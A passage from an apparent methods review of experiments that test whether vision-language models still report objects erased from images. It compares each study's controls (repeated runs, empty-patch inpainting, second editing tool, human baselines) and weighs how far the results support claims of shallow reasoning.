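Suppose a model's answers flip in 12% of cases after an object is removed, 7% after an empty patch is inpainted, and 4% when the question is simply repeated. Then roughly 5 percentage points come from losing the object, 3 from traces of editing, and 4 from chance, though flips from different causes don't add up exactly. People's answers would help show how much of the 5 points was sensible use of context.

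No experiment in the next table used all four controls, and none inpainted an empty patch.

| Experiment | Repeated runs | Empty patch | Second editor | People and the edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Not needed for fixed answers | No | No | Judged the stored answer |
| Gupta and colleagues | Not needed for fixed answers | No inpainting | No inpainting | No |
| Yeh and colleagues | None reported | No | No | None reported |
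| Moon and colleagues | None reported | No | No | Checked and repaired the edits |
| Luo and colleagues | Two | No | Two editors, on different items | Answered the models' question |
| Ding and colleagues | Five, for one model | No | Yes, for one model | Judged a sample of edits and responses |
| Wen and colleagues | Five descriptions per picture | No | Yes, for the models only | Described every picture |

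A second editing tool is most informative when both tools remove the same object from the same picture. Luo and colleagues used two tools on different items, so any difference in results could also come from the items. When Ding and colleagues switched tools in the 2025 version of their test, the average score changed by only 0.02 to 0.03. But two tools can produce the same average while causing failures on different pictures, so researchers should also report how often the results for each picture agree.

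Gupta and colleagues edited vectors, so they would need a different control. They could replace the vector for a red bus with the vector for another red bus from a different photograph. If this changed as many answers as swapping in the vector for a car, the kind of object swapped in would hardly matter.

### How far the results support the charge of shallow reasoning

Yeh and colleagues' own experiment is the weakest evidence for their conclusion. They used none of the four controls, so any of the four explanations could account for the lower scores.

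The invariant test of Agarwal and colleagues supports the claim that models are fragile, but it has no control that edits an empty patch of the image, so it can't separate reliance on the erased object from a reaction to the edit. Gupta and colleagues avoided inpainting and defined relevance more precisely, so their results are better evidence that irrelevant objects can change an answer. Those results don't show whether a model with poor perception was wrong to use those objects.

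The strongest evidence comes from questions about the missing thing. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, most of the models usually still reported erased objects, while their answers about other things rarely changed. Luo and colleagues ran their test repeatedly and also gave it to people, who answered the same question almost perfectly, so neither chance nor an unclear picture can explain the models' high error rates. These results support the claim that models give too much weight to what a scene normally contains. They don't show that the fault lies in reasoning, since a model that fails to see that something is missing could reason well and still give the wrong answer.

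The failures that Ding and colleagues found could come from poor perception, reliance on expectation or false reporting. Wen and colleagues found a difference in emphasis between models and people, which is weaker evidence of shallow reasoning than those failures are.

The missing empty-patch control would be inexpensive. Luo and colleagues spent about $18 to ask all nine models one question about each of 904 pictures. The control would add 452 pictures, each a copy of an original with a patch of background inpainted. At the same rate, these would add about $9 per run, plus the cost of making the edits.
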